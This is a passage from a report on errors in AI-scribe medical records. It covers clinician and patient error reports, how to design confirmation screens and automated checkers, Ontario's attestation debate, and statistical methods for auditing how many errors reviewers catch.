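### Safety reports from clinicians

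Without audits, most of what is known about AI errors in working record systems comes from people who noticed an error and reported it. These reports are weaker evidence than an audit because they can establish that a kind of error happens, and sometimes that it got past a reviewer, but not how often.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments on individual notes that physicians at a large US hospital system typed into Abridge's AI scribe app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe for 50,123 visits. Only 55 of them left comments, 467 in total. The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and set aside 77 that were unrelated to safety.

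The largest group of the remaining 390 comments (72, or 18.5%) concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for changing a dose gradually. Another 59 were mainly about missing parts of discussions, such as the risks and benefits of surgery, and 37 were about scribe errors in who said what or who was present. Some physicians also reported notes with diagnoses that the patient did not have. The kinds of error are much the same as those in tests of drafts, which is some evidence that the tests resemble real use.

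These comments are indirect evidence about signed records because they describe drafts. A physician who reported a wrong dose had seen it and presumably fixed it, so the errors left in signed records are probably ones that nobody commented on.

The 390 comments amount to 0.8% of the 50,123 visits, which may understate the error rate because, as Dai and colleagues point out, physicians may correct an error without reporting it. When Taylor and colleagues asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate particular drafts, the physicians had concerns about roughly a third of them. The hospitals differed, and the products may have too, but most of the gap is probably because the Davis physicians were asked for their views, while the 390 comments were volunteered.

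The number of comments also depends on who chooses to comment. One physician wrote 151 of the 467. The second-largest group of safety comments, about sleep medicine, apparently reflects one sleep specialist's frequent comments, so it isn't evidence that the scribe performs especially badly in those visits. Dai and colleagues rightly describe their results as signals that safety problems exist and make no claim about the size of the risk.

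### Errors that patients find

Patients usually read a note or letter after a clinician has had the chance to correct and sign it, so any genuine errors they report are ones the clinician did not correct.

The largest survey, reported in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (2020), is from 2017, before hospitals used generative AI scribes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues asked patients of three US health systems whether they had ever found a mistake in their visit notes, not counting spelling. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the previous year, 4,830 (21.1%) said yes. About 42% of those, or 8.9% of all the readers, considered the mistake serious.

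The researchers classified 356 descriptions of mistakes that patients considered very serious:

| What the mistake concerned | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 27.5% |
| Medical history | 23.9% |
| Medication or allergies | 14.0% |
| Tests, procedures or results | 8.4% |
| Physical examination, including examinations that never happened | 6.7% |
| Notes about a different patient | 6.5% |
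| Left and right confused | 3.4% |

Several of the errors that patients reported look like AI scribe errors, but people made all of them without an AI scribe. One patient's notes listed lung cancer, which the patient had never had, although the patient had once had a collapsed lung. Another patient found a tenfold dosing error in a note that a second doctor was using for an infusion. Anyone who investigates such an error today therefore has to establish where it came from before blaming the software.

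Healthwatch England's August 2026 warning is specifically about AI scribes. Besides the dropped "null" and the false Prozac instruction, The Next Web describes a case in which the scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. According to Healthwatch, such errors may stay in the record if the patient doesn't catch them.

These cases are the most direct evidence in this area that wrong AI-written text reaches patients, and they deserve more weight than their small number suggests, because most patients never compare a letter with what the doctor said. It isn't clear from published accounts whether a clinician read each text and missed the error or never read it. England has 27 different AI scribes in use, according to The Next Web, but nobody has published how many letters they wrote while Healthwatch was collecting its 44 stories, so the stories can't be used to calculate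 a rate or compare products.

Surveys of patients do have a denominator, but their results differ. The share of patients who had found an error was 12.4% in *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, which also cites an earlier figure of 7.7%. It was 17.8% in *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* and 21.1% in Bell's survey. The surveys differed in which patients read the records and what they could see, and the records may also have differed in quality.

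Bell's data show that finding mistakes depends a lot on the reader. Among people who had read one note, 9.9% had found a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. People who worked in health care were more likely to have found one than others (30.9% against 19.4%), although their notes were probably no worse. Only 21.7% of recipients answered the survey, and people who had found a mistake had more reason to reply. The percentages are also shares of patients, each of whom may have read many notes, so they don't measure the share of notes that contain an error.

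Some of the problems that patients report are honest disagreements with a doctor about what they decided or whether a description is fair, rather than errors. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analyzed 1,655 comments that patients had attached to their records, and 590 of them (35.7%) concerned errors, missing information or disagreements. One patient wrote that the injury was to the left foot, not the right, which an examination would quickly settle. Another disputed having agreed to start a drug, and only a recording could settle that. The 35.7% is a share of comments, not the share of records that are wrong.

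### What payment audits can detect

Insurers and public health programs audit medical records too, to check that the notes justify what the provider billed. These audits can miss wrong diagnosis codes that a clinician accepted with one click, because they usually treat the signed record as the source. If the software also writes the false diagnosis into the note, the note and the code agree, and an auditor who reads only the record has no reason to object.

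Hidden recordings in the Veterans Affairs study show how much an audit of notes alone can miss. Weiner and colleagues compared the billing level supported by each visit's note with the level supported by its recording. The notes supported level 4, the second-highest of five levels on the American scale, for 40 of the 105 visits, and an auditor with only the notes could have approved all 40. The recordings supported that level for only 23. The note supported a higher level than the recording in 21 cases and a lower one in 4.

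To connect an unsupported code with one-click review, the auditor would also need to know that software suggested the code and that someone accepted the suggestion. The claim doesn't show this, because an unsupported diabetes code looks the same whether it came from an accepted suggestion, a wrong menu selection or an old entry that somebody copied forward. The record may not show it either, because FHIR leaves the provenance entry optional.

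## Designing a confirmation step

A practice that receives 200 AI suggestions a day would need more than three hours to review each one for a minute, so the designer of its confirmation step must decide which suggestions get that much review. Health systems make some of these decisions when they buy and set up the software, and others when they plan their staff's time.

### Which suggestions to show and how to accept them

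The simplest way to give reviewers less to read is to hide suggestions that exactly repeat what the record already contains. If the hospital letter and the patient's medication list both show ramipril 5 mg daily, the reviewer gains little by accepting it again. Suppose 120 of the 200 suggestions are such repeats, and 4 of the other 80 are wrong. Hiding the repeats raises the share of wrong suggestions on the screen from 2% to 5%. People searching images miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so reviewers may catch more of the errors.

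Hiding suggestions that the software is unsure of is risky, because clinicians may take a withheld answer as a "no", as they perhaps did in the selective prediction experiment. A practice can avoid this by showing the suggestion with its uncertainty kept in the wording, as in "possible angina".

With item-by-item acceptance, the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion separately. At three seconds a click, 80 items take four minutes, which is manageable, but a tired reviewer can click down a list as mechanically as they press "accept all". A mixed design is probably better, with bulk acceptance for items that could do little harm if wrong, such as the date of a clinic appointment, and separate decisions for drugs, allergies and diagnoses. Rejecting an item should take no more effort than accepting it, because requiring a written reason for every rejection gives busy reviewers an incentive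 to accept.

Tick boxes should start empty. If the software ticks them in advance, a suggestion enters the record even when the reviewer does nothing. Empty boxes keep the suggestion in the queue, but a real allergy can then sit there while another doctor prescribes the drug, so prescribers should be able to see that an allergy suggestion is waiting.

Software should also withdraw the original suggestion as soon as someone starts to edit it, which would prevent the mistake the NHS described in the London case.

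### Showing the source and marking what is unknown

The confirmation screen should show each suggestion beside the passage it came from. For the suggestion "Diabetes mellitus", the reviewer should see the consultant's words, "Diabetes excluded (HbA1c 38 mmol/mol)", and can then compare the two in a few seconds instead of searching through two pages. The passage has to include the whole sentence, because highlighting only "diabetes" would repeat the software's mistake of missing the word "excluded". It should preferably include the neighboring sentences too, since a doctor may reverse a statement immediately after making it, as the one who proposed a thumb splint did.

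The program should copy the passage from the letter or transcript instead of letting a language model write out a quotation. A text search can then verify that the words appear in the source. A false reference can make a wrong entry look checked. In the data-checking experiment, for example, the model cited page numbers for entries that were wrong.

Showing clinicians the source passage may help, since those who could look at the heart tracing accepted only a minority of the computer's wrong readings. But in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better display did little to improve accuracy. The passage also can't reveal a contradiction on another page. For data taken from conversations, the organization has to keep a transcript or recording until the review is finished, so it holds sensitive material for longer.

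Software also needs a way to record that a question is unresolved. The scribe that recorded an aspirin allergy after an inaudible answer could have displayed "Allergies discussed, answer unclear", so that a reviewer would know to ask the patient. "Not discussed", "discussed but unclear" and "the patient has none" should be separate choices, since only the last is a fact about the patient.

Finer distinctions may be harder to apply. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that checks hospital summaries against the patient's record. The system labels each statement as supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed. Clinicians using the same labels often disagreed about the last two, and the system applied "not supported" more frequently than they did. A single mark meaning "the source doesn't establish this" may work better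 for a busy reviewer.

Marking a gap doesn't guarantee that anyone will fill it. Some clinicians signed dictations with the question marks still in them. With discrete fields, a record system can go further and block clinicians from filing an allergy as complete while the reaction is blank.

### Stronger checks for allergies, drugs, doses and new diagnoses

Reviewers can spend more effort on a few kinds of entry, starting with allergies and medication, which formed the largest group of verified errors in the scribe census by Fox and colleagues. Doses also merit closer review because a wrong number usually looks as plausible as the right one. So do new diagnoses, because other software acts on them, which is how the woman with normal blood sugar came to be invited for eye screening.

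A fixed rule for which suggestions get closer review, such as "every new allergy gets the stronger check", is easier for staff to learn than AI ratings of importance and avoids the inconsistency in those ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that two leading models agreed little better than chance when they graded the importance of the same details (kappa 0.18). Agreement was higher with written criteria (kappa 0.66), but that comparison used a different pair of models and more items.

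A stronger check for doses is to have the reviewer read the letter and type the number before seeing the software's answer. If she types 5 and the software has 50, the mismatch is hard to overlook. The software's answer influences her less this way, but the check takes up much of the time that extraction was supposed to save, so it suits perhaps a handful of high-risk drugs. Reviewers will also soon find it as routine as a single click if it covers half of all suggestions.

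### A suggested penicillin allergy under two designs

In another invented example, a doctor asks a patient about penicillin. He answers, "My daughter comes out in a rash with it, but I've always been fine." The AI scribe suggests "Penicillin allergy: rash" for the patient's own record, along with four correct and fairly minor items.

In the one-click design, all five boxes are already ticked above an "Accept all" button. To see what the patient said, the doctor has to open the transcript and search it for "penicillin".

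In the stronger design, the four minor items share one button, while the allergy has its own panel. The patient's sentence appears at the top. Below it, the doctor chooses who had the reaction (the patient, someone else or unclear). If she chooses the patient, she selects the reaction from a list with nothing preselected. She then presses "Add" or "Don't add".

| What the doctor does | Actions, one-click design | Actions, stronger design |
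|---|---|---|
| Accepts all five items without checking | 1 | 4 |
| Brings up the patient's words | 2 | 0 |
| Checks the allergy, rejects it and accepts the rest | 4 | 3 |
| Checks the allergy, accepts it and accepts the rest | 3 | 4 |

Under the one-click design, catching the error takes four times as many actions as missing it, while under the stronger design it takes one fewer. The doctor also can't correctly answer the question about who had the reaction without noticing whose rash it was.

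The doctor can still answer the confirmation question without reading the source text, because the suggestion contains the word "rash". The software should hide that detail until she has chosen. Rejecting is also slightly quicker than accepting, which could tempt a hurried doctor to discard a real allergy. If she chooses "unclear", the item should stay in the queue where prescribers can see it, and someone should ask the patient.

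The panel adds three clicks per suggestion for a doctor who would otherwise have accepted everything unread. Ten allergy suggestions a day would add 30 clicks. Using the panel for all 200 of the practice's suggestions would add 600, and people would probably find a way around it.

### Prompts for missing information

Neither screen would help if the patient had an allergy and the scribe left it out, because there would be no suggestion to check. A general reminder such as "Have you checked for omissions?" leaves the reviewer to search the whole conversation. More specific prompts could ask about a change of medicine, a test to repeat, a referral to make, or a symptom for which the patient should return.

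A clinic could write such a list for each common type of visit or letter. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a similar method for evaluating AI-written discharge summaries. Clinicians name the key facts, and several AI models then vote on whether the summary includes each one. The models' votes agreed closely with the majority view of seven physicians (kappa 0.81) and were statistically no worse than a single expert's judgment.

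That result concerns facts that a clinician had already identified, but identifying them is the hard part of confirmation. A standard list for a diabetes clinic would include the next blood test but might omit the patient's remark that she can no longer afford her tablets. Long lists also encourage clinicians to tick items automatically. They are likely to answer four or five prompts about commonly missed information more honestly than thirty.

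### Review with the patient, second readers and protected time

The patient is often the best available source for allergies, current medicines and family history. If the draft is ready before the visit ends, the doctor can read those items aloud, and the man in the example can point out that his daughter has the allergy. An early draft also lets the doctor check the note while she still remembers the visit.

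Reading entries back to the patient takes time from the appointment, and some parts of a note, such as a suspicion of abuse, may be unsafe to read aloud with a relative in the room. The doctor can read back only the entries the patient can judge. For hospital letters, staff could check entries with the patient by telephone or at the next visit, though probably only for important changes.

A second reader can catch what the first one missed, but human checking takes a lot of time. In a study by Chung and colleagues, 25 clinicians spent a combined 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians on each statement. That is about 2.4 minutes per judgment, or well over an hour for a summary with 30 statements. The clinicians had to search whole hospital charts, and comparing one allergy with a two-page letter would be much quicker. Even so, few practices would have time for a second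 reading of everything. They could manage one for new allergies and high-risk doses. The second person would need to work from the source without seeing the first person's decision.

Software is much faster than physicians at general scoring. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI models as evaluators, cites a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a model took 22 seconds to assess a summary and physicians took about ten minutes. The model's scores agreed well with the physicians'. But it rated qualities such as accuracy and organization, and a summary with one wrong dose can still get a good overall rating.

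All of these measures take staff time, and managers may overestimate how much of it the scribe frees up if they rely on doctors' impressions. TechTarget describes a study of AI-drafted discharge summaries in which more than 65% of clinicians thought they saved time, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes per summary. The measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

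A hospital can use its own workload to estimate how much time doctors need for review. A doctor with 20 visits a day needs 15 minutes just to read the drafts, assuming each is 168 words and takes 45 seconds. She needs an hour and a half if she spends 4.5 minutes on each, as clinicians did when editing notes in a simulation. The real figure probably lies between the two. If her schedule doesn't include this time, the hospital is relying on her to work late or skim. Protected time leaves room for fewer appointments. It makes careful review possible but doesn't ensure it, because a doctor may spend the time on other work.

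### Ontario's case for an enforced attestation

An attestation is a reviewer's statement, usually a tick or signature, that they have checked the content. Ontario relied on guidance to get AI scribes' notes checked and did not require vendors to build in an attestation. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario require vendors to add controls that make users attest that they have reviewed the notes.

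Supply Ontario said it agreed, but it committed only to asking vendors whether products bought in future could feasibly make users confirm that they have reviewed the notes. That leaves the 20 approved products unchanged. By contrast, the agency said it had already made annual security reports a requirement in all its current scribe contracts. Doctors may also buy scribes outside the approved list, so even a firm rule for future purchases would not cover every scribe they use.

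The first argument for the tick is record-keeping. To enforce an attestation, software has to distinguish notes that someone claims to have checked from notes that nobody has opened, and it can then hold back the unopened ones. Software could use the same distinction to block the disclosure of unreviewed text, as Ontario's privacy commissioner wants. The tick also records who made the claim and when. It may make some doctors pause, and it removes any later doubt about whether they understood that reviewing the note was their job.

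Doctors already sign their notes, and in doing so they claim much the same thing as they would by ticking a confirmation box. Two doctors had signed each of the emergency department notes in which observers could confirm only about half of the physical examination. A doctor can tick another box beside the signature in a second without reading the page. If a harmful error surfaces later, the tick will make it easier to blame the doctor, even if the hospital gave her no time to read the note or transcript to check it against.

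The Ontario audit contains good evidence against relying on unverified attestations. All 20 approved vendors declared that they maintained the required security documents, but 11 submitted no independent audit report or certification. In Healthy Debate, two family doctors who use AI scribes call this reliance on vendors' own word the audit's most significant finding and ask for independent verification. Their argument about vendors also applies to doctors who confirm AI-extracted data. The Auditor General did not accept a vendor's signed statement as proof that its test notes were unedited, and a doctor's tick is no better proof that the doctor read the data.

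On balance, Ontario should require the confirmation tick but not expect it to catch many errors. A more specific statement would be more useful than "I have reviewed this note". For example, the doctor could record whether she compared the medicines with the transcript, confirmed them with the patient or relied on memory. She would have to think about what she had done, and she could answer honestly when the recording was gone. The hospital would also learn how often its staff had no source to check.

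### Automated checks of what a draft contains

A second AI program can check every statement without fatigue. VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, splits a summary into short statements, searches the patient's record for up to 50 relevant facts for each one, gives the statement and the facts to a language model, and returns a verdict with an explanation. In one example, it flagged a sentence about a patient "intubated due to worsening septic shock" because the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason for the breathing tube.

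In the 2025 preprint, the best version of VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 92.7% of sentences from AI-written summaries. Fox and colleagues give the figure from the final paper, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, as 93.2% (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%). HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) presents the system as a response to concern about fabrications in AI-written notes.

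On shorter claims, VeriFact scored 88.8%, practically the same as the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%. The preprint suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but it compares that 88.5% with VeriFact's 92.7% on whole sentences. The comparison also favors VeriFact because its verdicts were compared with a majority decision, while each clinician was compared with other individuals, whose mistakes and unusual judgments lower the agreement.

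High agreement with clinicians can also hide poor error detection. VeriFact judged 27 of the 30 statements in its example summary to be supported. If that share were typical and correct, a program that approved everything would agree with the clinicians 90% of the time and catch no errors. Unsupported statements matter most, but the clinicians disagreed about them. When at least one of three clinicians had marked a short claim from an AI summary "not supported", their agreement was 34%. Selecting such claims makes disagreement more likely, but the clinicians' judgments, the standard for evaluating the software, are still least reliable where a reviewer most needs help.

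The test records, mainly intensive care notes, came from a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, according to the description of the published data in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). Results may differ for a family doctor's notes. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. Once the London man's false summary was on file, a checker of this kind could have cited it as support for the next mention of diabetes. A true statement from today's visit may also have no support in the record because it is new.

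Chung and colleagues suggest using the scores to reject or revise text before a clinician sees it. That should leave fewer errors on the screen, but their rarity may make them easier to miss. If the clinician does see the results, it seems safer to mark only the doubtful statements. Green ticks beside all the others would encourage her to skip them, including any that the checker wrongly passed.

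### Why automated checkers miss omissions

VeriFact doesn't check for missing facts. Other checkers do, using both the transcript and the note. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works. They prepared notes that contained every important fact on a list drawn from the transcript, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered a statement in others. The main test set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement and 112 complete notes.

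Eight standard checker designs scored each faulty note and a version of it without the fault. They ranked the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained something false, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Omissions are harder for the model to detect because they leave no words in the note to check against the transcript. People may have less trouble with omissions, since the physicians in Biro's test with patient messages caught them about as often as other errors.

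Instructing a checker to report omissions achieved little. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they included the company's own checker in their study. It had been instructed not to count omissions as errors. When the researchers replaced that line with an instruction to report omissions, detection rose to 25.6% of incomplete notes, but the checker also flagged 12.1% of complete ones, too many for routine use by the researchers' standard.

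It helped to change the task so that the program first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. One was a chain of separate steps, in which the step that lists the facts has no access to the note. The other was a single long instruction to a model that was given both texts and allowed to reason.

| Checker | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | What the reviewer receives |
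|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard design that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Best standard design that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | Pass or fail |
| List and check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation |
| List and check, single instruction | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score below 10 |

Suppose 18% of 1,000 drafts have an omission, the share physicians reported in the Davis pilot. At these rates, the version with separate steps would flag about 44 of the 180 incomplete notes and 22 complete ones. The single instruction would flag about 66 incomplete notes and 51 complete ones. At least 114 incomplete notes would go unflagged with either version, so a reviewer still needs to look for missing facts when the checker flags nothing.

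The single instruction finds more omissions and costs about a tenth as much when each visit produces one note (4.6 US cents). But a low score leaves the reviewer to read everything again. With the separate steps, she can see that the note lacks the patient's clindamycin allergy and check that in seconds. A completeness percentage is less useful. On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission 92.9%, so a reviewer who saw "93% complete" on a screen could hardly tell whether the note had an omission.

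The successful method resembles the way the researchers built the test, which may have given it an advantage. However, they report that a cruder list-and-check program with entirely different instructions separated faulty from complete notes about equally well. A physician also reviewed ten selected disagreements between the separate-steps version and a standard checker, and sided with the separate-steps version in all of them. But ten cases are few, and the physician was one of the researchers. The thresholds also failed to carry over to notes from commercial scribes. The single instruction flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, which included 44% of the commercial notes with no verified error. Any hospital would have to reset the threshold using its own notes.

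Both versions of the checker do worst when a fact missing from one part of the note appears in another. The version with a single instruction caught 4 of 57 such omissions, and the version with separate steps caught none. In a narrative note, a mention elsewhere may be enough for a careful reader. But prescribing software won't raise a warning if the allergy appears only in the treatment plan and not in the allergy list. A checker for discrete fields should therefore compare the transcript with the allergy list alone, so that a mention elsewhere can't hide the omission.

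## Auditing whether confirmation catches errors

A hospital that redesigns its allergy screen or adds an automated checker has to compare three versions of each entry in a sample to learn whether its staff now catch more errors. These are the source (a recording, transcript or letter), the suggestion exactly as the software produced it, and the signed version. Song and colleagues did this in Seoul for one invented splint, which they traced into six doctors' notes, but a hospital would need to do it for hundreds of entries.

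Three rates determine how many errors the signed records still contain. Let p be the share of suggestions that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of right suggestions that reviewers spoil. Then:

residual error rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

The term p(1 − c) covers the errors that reviewers missed, and (1 − p)f covers the errors they introduced. Suppose the software fills in 10,000 fields and gets 3% of them (300) wrong, and reviewers introduce no errors (f = 0). If reviewers catch 30% of the wrong entries, 210 errors remain in the signed records; if they catch 90%, 30 remain. But about 30 would also remain if the software got only 43 fields wrong and reviewers caught 30% of them. An audit of signed records measures only the left side of the equation, so it can't distinguish careful reviewers from good software.

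Even if reviewers rarely change a correct suggestion to a wrong one, they can add many errors, because most suggestions are correct. If they make this mistake on 1% of the 9,700 correct suggestions, they add 97 errors. If they catch 30% of the 300 wrong suggestions, they remove only 90, so the records would be slightly more accurate without review.

### Keeping the source long enough

Many hospitals couldn't run this audit today because the source is deleted once the clinician signs. EverHealth, a scribe vendor, deletes the recording when the clinician finalizes the note. NHS England tells organizations they could delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. An audit of confirmation would seem to fit that exception. But NHS England's suggested wording for informing patients includes a promise to delete the recording once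 the clinician has checked the notes. A hospital that uses this wording would have to change it before keeping any recordings for an audit.

Other organizations keep recordings for longer. UCSF Health in San Francisco deletes them within 30 days, which would allow a monthly audit if auditors collected their sample promptly. Commure keeps audio, transcripts and generated outputs for six years, according to its *Data retention policy*. Athelas' *Scribe retention policy* lets each site set its own period and advises starting with one long enough for audits, since deleted data can't be restored. A hospital should also check that the stored output is the original draft, not the clinician's edited version.

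There are good reasons to delete recordings. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* mentions the security risk of storing identifiable audio and the legal exposure if a transcript differs from the signed note. Auditors look for those same differences, so a hospital's lawyers may want recordings deleted while its safety team wants them kept.

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping recordings under restricted access for a short period, either until the clinician has validated the transcript or for a fixed time reserved for quality checks. An audit of confirmation needs the fixed time, because it can't start until the clinician has finished. The hospital can limit the privacy risk by choosing its sample when the software produces the draft, exempting only those recordings from deletion, and deleting them after the audit. Clinicians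 should know that audits take place but not which entries are in the sample, or they may check those entries more carefully.

The vendor often holds the recordings, so the hospital's contract needs to cover them. *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, recommends settling who controls recordings and outputs, how long the vendor keeps them, and what audit rights the customer has.

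### Choosing the sample

Auditors should sample from the AI's suggestions rather than from the signed record. Rejected suggestions never reach the record, so a sample of signed entries would leave out many of the errors that reviewers caught.

A simple random sample would contain few allergies, doses or new diagnoses. Misrai and colleagues recommend sampling randomly within each level of clinical risk and also reviewing certain serious events. Their article is a policy proposal for auditing medical decisions from transcripts, but the sampling method suits audits of confirmation equally well. The hospital should exclude those additional cases from its error rates because they would not be chosen at random.

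If auditors check a larger share of the high-risk fields, they have to reweight the results afterwards. In this invented example, they check half of the high-risk fields and one in 18 of the others:

| | High-risk fields | Other fields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested in a month | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Checked by auditors | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong suggestions found | 60 | 10 | 70 |
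| Wrong suggestions that reviewers had caught | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Weight of each checked field | 2 | 18 | |
| Estimated wrong suggestions in the month | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Estimated number caught in the month | 60 | 36 | 96 |

The unweighted catch rate is 32 of 70, or 46%, but weighted to represent the whole month, it is 96 of 300, or 32%. If reviewers had caught just one more of the ten errors in the other fields, the weighted rate would have been six percentage points higher. The hospital should therefore also report the catch rate for high-risk fields separately.

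A sample of suggestions can't include facts that the software left out. To find omissions, auditors need a random set of whole letters and visits, and they should list the facts that belong in the record before they see what the software suggested. Fox and colleagues had AI models make such lists from transcripts of invented consultations. Of the 30 lists, 27 passed the researchers' checks, and those 27 included 646 of the 650 facts that the writers had put into the transcripts. Real conversations are messier, so a person should check any list that a model makes.

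A clinician's note about the same visit is not a safe substitute for the source. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

Auditors should also log the date and software version of every suggestion. Fox and colleagues got no version number for any of the three products in the August 2026 census. If a vendor updates its model between two audits without telling anyone, the hospital may credit its staff training for an improvement that came from the software.

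### Writing the error standard first

Auditors should define what counts as an error before they look at any entries. In the census, changing the standard raised the share of notes with an error from 28% to 97%, so auditors who set the standard afterwards could largely choose their result.

The standard matters most for arguable errors. When Fox and colleagues reviewed alleged cases of text under the wrong heading, 4.3% were upheld under their strict instruction and 88.5% under their lenient one. A hospital must therefore decide in advance whether a penicillin allergy counts as correct if it appears in the treatment plan but not in the allergy list. For discrete fields, this misplacement should count as an error, because prescribing software may check only the list. The standard should also cover reasonable inferences, such as "viral infection" for a cough and a runny nose, and cases where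 the patient contradicts the existing record.

An audit also needs written definitions of severity. On the 0-to-5 scale that Taylor and colleagues used, physicians gave a 2 to a note that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, a 3 to a false statement that the patient took methadone, and a 4 to a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Another hospital might well consider the methadone error worse than the diabetes error. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective and need local calibration.

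Fox and colleagues sorted errors into three grades. A critical error could plausibly change treatment or safety, a supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. Two clinicians graded 32 findings between them. They matched the grades already assigned in 25 cases and differed by one grade in the other seven. Three grades are probably enough for a hospital audit, since six would leave only a handful of errors in each.

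### Two reviewers and the four outcomes

Two auditors should check each entry without knowing who confirmed it or what the other auditor found. For a discrete field, each auditor reads the source and writes down the correct value before seeing the AI's suggestion or the signed version. A program can then compare the auditor's value with both. For a note, the auditors can check the AI draft and the signed version as separate, unlabeled documents in random order.

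Auditors who see only suspected errors may agree with nearly all of them, as the two clinicians who checked the census findings did. Auditors should therefore also review many ordinary entries, including some that the organizers already know are correct.

Even careful auditors will disagree. In a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A third person should settle disagreements, and the hospital should keep the original judgments so that it can publish how often the auditors agreed.

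Each entry then goes into one of the four outcomes, according to whether the suggestion was right and whether the signed version is. Some cases need care:

| Source | Suggestion | Signed version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramipril 5 mg | Ramipril 50 mg | Ramipril 15 mg | Wrong and missed, despite the edit |
| Repeat the blood test in a year | Nothing | Nothing | Wrong and missed (an omission) |
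| Repeat the blood test in a year | Nothing | Repeat in a year | Wrong and caught |
| Possible angina | Possible angina | Angina | Right and spoiled |
| Recording with no mention of a rash | Nothing | Rash on left arm | Indeterminate |

The rash is indeterminate because the doctor may have seen it and said nothing. Misrai and colleagues recommend a separate category for such cases so that auditors don't have to guess. The hospital can then calculate the catch rate with and without them. If reviewers caught 10 of 30 clear errors, and six indeterminate suggestions were also wrong, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 10 of 36 (28%) to 16 of 36 (44%).

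The audit report should break down results by severity and type of error. A catch rate of 10 in 30 could mean that reviewers corrected nine of ten misspelled names but only one of 20 wrong doses. In *AI Scribe Safety*, a journal letter, Sorin and Klang (2026) also want researchers to follow errors after signature into later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries. Auditors could do some of this by recording whether anyone had already copied or acted on each error that remained after review. If they find a dangerous error, they should tell the treating clinician immediately, without waiting for the report.

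Misrai and colleagues want a body outside line management to run audits. They also want clinicians to have the right to contest findings, and audits to be kept separate from disciplinary procedures. That separation also makes statistical sense. If 50 clinicians share 1,000 audited fields and 3% of the suggestions are wrong, each clinician has faced fewer than one wrong suggestion on average, which is too few to judge how carefully any of them reads.

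### How many errors an audit needs

An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen fields sounds large, but at an error rate of 3% it contains only about 30 wrong suggestions, and the catch rate depends entirely on those 30. If reviewers caught 10, the estimate is 33%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage from a small sample, is:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

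Here r is the observed rate (1/3), n is the number of errors (30), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. By this formula, the reviewers might be catching anywhere from about 19% to 51% of the errors.

Suppose the hospital then redesigns the screen, repeats the audit and finds that reviewers caught 15 of 30. Even an improvement this large could easily be due to chance. To estimate a catch rate near 33% to within ten percentage points, auditors need about 85 wrong suggestions, or roughly 2,800 fields. To get within five points, they need about 340 wrong suggestions and more than 11,000 fields.

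The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If one hurried doctor confirmed 12 of the 30, or if several errors came from the same visit, the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. Fox and colleagues dealt with this in the census by repeatedly resampling whole consultations instead of individual notes. A hospital can resample by clinician in the same way.

If two auditors each spend two minutes per field, checking 1,000 fields takes about 67 hours in total. A small practice could pool results with neighboring practices, collect them over a year, or use seeded errors.

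### Errors that both auditors miss

Auditors miss errors too, as the annotators did in Zhou's audit of dictated notes. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the errors two auditors find to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose the first auditor finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, with 16 in common. Together they found 28 different errors. The second auditor found 16 of the first one's 24, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is 30 (24 × 20 ÷ 16), so about two errors escaped both auditors.

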